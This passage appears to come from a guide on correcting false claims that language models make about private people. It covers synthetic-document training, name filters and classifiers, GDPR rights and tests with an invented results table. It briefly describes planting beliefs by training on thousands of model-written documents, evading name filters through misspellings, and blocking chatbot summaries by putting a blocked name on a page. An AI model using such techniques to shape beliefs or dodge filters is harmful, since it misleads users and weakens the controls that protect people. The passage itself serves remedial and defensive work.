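Slocum and colleagues had more success training models on thousands of invented documents. A company could use the same technique to teach a model something true about Voss. If similar numbers apply, the company would need 2,000 to 10,000 documents per claim, which another language model could write cheaply. The documents should state what is true rather than deny the accusation.

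Adding thousands of new documents about Voss, a private person, would make her far more prominent in the training data, and the model might then answer more questions about her, including ones it should decline. To correct the evaluative claim, the company would also have to decide which opinion of her its model should express, and a politician could ask for the same kind of correction.

### Blocking output about a name

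A filter is software outside the model that blocks questions or answers containing a certain name or claim. It is quick to install and doesn't require tracing the claim to training documents, so it suits an urgent complaint about an accusation that appears in none of them.

Simple filters miss misspellings and descriptions of the person that don't use their name. A classifier, which is a model trained to recognise forbidden requests, handles these better. In tests for *ICCU* (2026), one classifier handled paraphrased questions well but was much less accurate in other languages. A system that compared questions by meaning, using embeddings trained on many languages, remained reliable.

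Filtering a name also affects everyone else who has it. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Hood had been the whistleblower in the case. Another was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. While the block lasted, anyone named David Mayer would have had trouble using ChatGPT to write a letter in his own name. People could also put a blocked name on a web page to stop the chatbot from summarising it.

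A narrower filter could block only answers that contain both "Mara Voss" and "fraud". But that would also block answers about her report on the accountant's trial, because she writes about crime.

OpenAI has offered people who complain a mixture of these remedies. It has a form for requesting the removal of personal data. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* predicted that the form would limit the damage without solving the problem. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a request from someone in the Netherlands for all the personal data used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index for finding a particular person in its training data. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but found no match for this person's. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training.

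Such a search would miss the blog post about Voss, which gives her name but not her email address. The Dutch complainant had already told OpenAI that its system made personal data too hard to access. The commission received no reply to its last message and then treated the case as settled.

### Rights to rectification and erasure

The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, to have personal data erased (Article 17). Regulators have disagreed about whether these rights apply to the model itself. According to Staufer, the authorities in Hamburg and Denmark argued that a language model's parameters don't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, holds that models trained on personal data aren't always anonymous.

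In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the French regulator CNIL applies both rights to training data and to any model from which someone can extract personal data. CNIL says this generally includes large language models trained on public sources. However, a company can weigh the harm to the person against the cost of a remedy. CNIL gives a false accusation of criminal conduct as an example of harm that could justify an objection.

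Someone who complains may have to help the company find the data. CNIL suggests that developers ask the person for the addresses of the relevant web pages and the questions that produced the answer. A trace helps because it identifies the blog post, whose address the company can then look up.

According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a company can meet many requests at once by retraining periodically. If retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL expects effective output filters, preferably general rules against producing personal data rather than lists of blocked names.

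The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published for consultation in July 2026, apply the duty of accuracy to a model's output as well as its training data. But the EDPB acknowledges that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. If sensitive data such as health information appears in the output, the EDPB tells companies to block it immediately and to consider unlearning in the longer term.

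A reliable filter would prevent most of the harm to Voss, which comes from people reading the claim, but it would leave the data in the model's parameters. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects to filters for this reason and contrasts them with search engines, which can verifiably stop listing a page for one person. The objection is stronger for models whose parameters are public, because anyone can run those without the filter.

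The rights are also less useful against opinions. Voss can show that she has no conviction, but she can't easily prove that "unreliable" is inaccurate data.

No regulator appears to have ordered a company to retrain a model over a false statement about a person. After ChatGPT produced a false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had committed murder, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model. The Irish regulator took the lead on the complaint in June 2025, and it was still pending in early 2026. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports.

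### How to test a correction

Testers should ask the model many questions before and after any remedy, with web search turned off, because asking once whether Voss has a conviction is a poor test. The questions should cover both the factual and the evaluative claim, in several wordings and languages, and include indirect ones, such as which local reporters to avoid. Testers should also ask about true details of Voss's life, people who share her name, and unrelated reporters.

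Here are invented results, with 100 answers in each row before the correction and 100 after it:

| Content of the answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Voss committed a crime (false), asked in English | 31 | 2 |
| The same false claim, asked in German | 28 | 24 |
| Voss is unreliable (unproved opinion) | 30 | 29 |
| Voss is a court reporter (true) | 85 | 50 |
| The property dealer named Voss went to prison for fraud (true) | 70 | 35 |
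| Unrelated court reporters committed crimes (false) | 3 | 3 |

This correction worked in English but barely in German, and it did not change the opinion. It also damaged true information about Voss and the property dealer. The unrelated reporters serve as controls. If accusations against them had also fallen sharply, the improvement might have come from a general update to the model.

A small sample of answers can miss a rare false claim. If the claim appears in none of 100 independent answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it appears in none of 1,000, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about 30 false accusations if people asked about Voss 10,000 times.

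A company can run a more sensitive test by measuring the probability the model assigns to the claim, for example with WikiMem's comparison of real and scrambled names. It should also test the model with its output filters off to see whether the claim is still in the parameters. Voss can't do either with a commercial chatbot, but she can save her questions and repeat them after each update.
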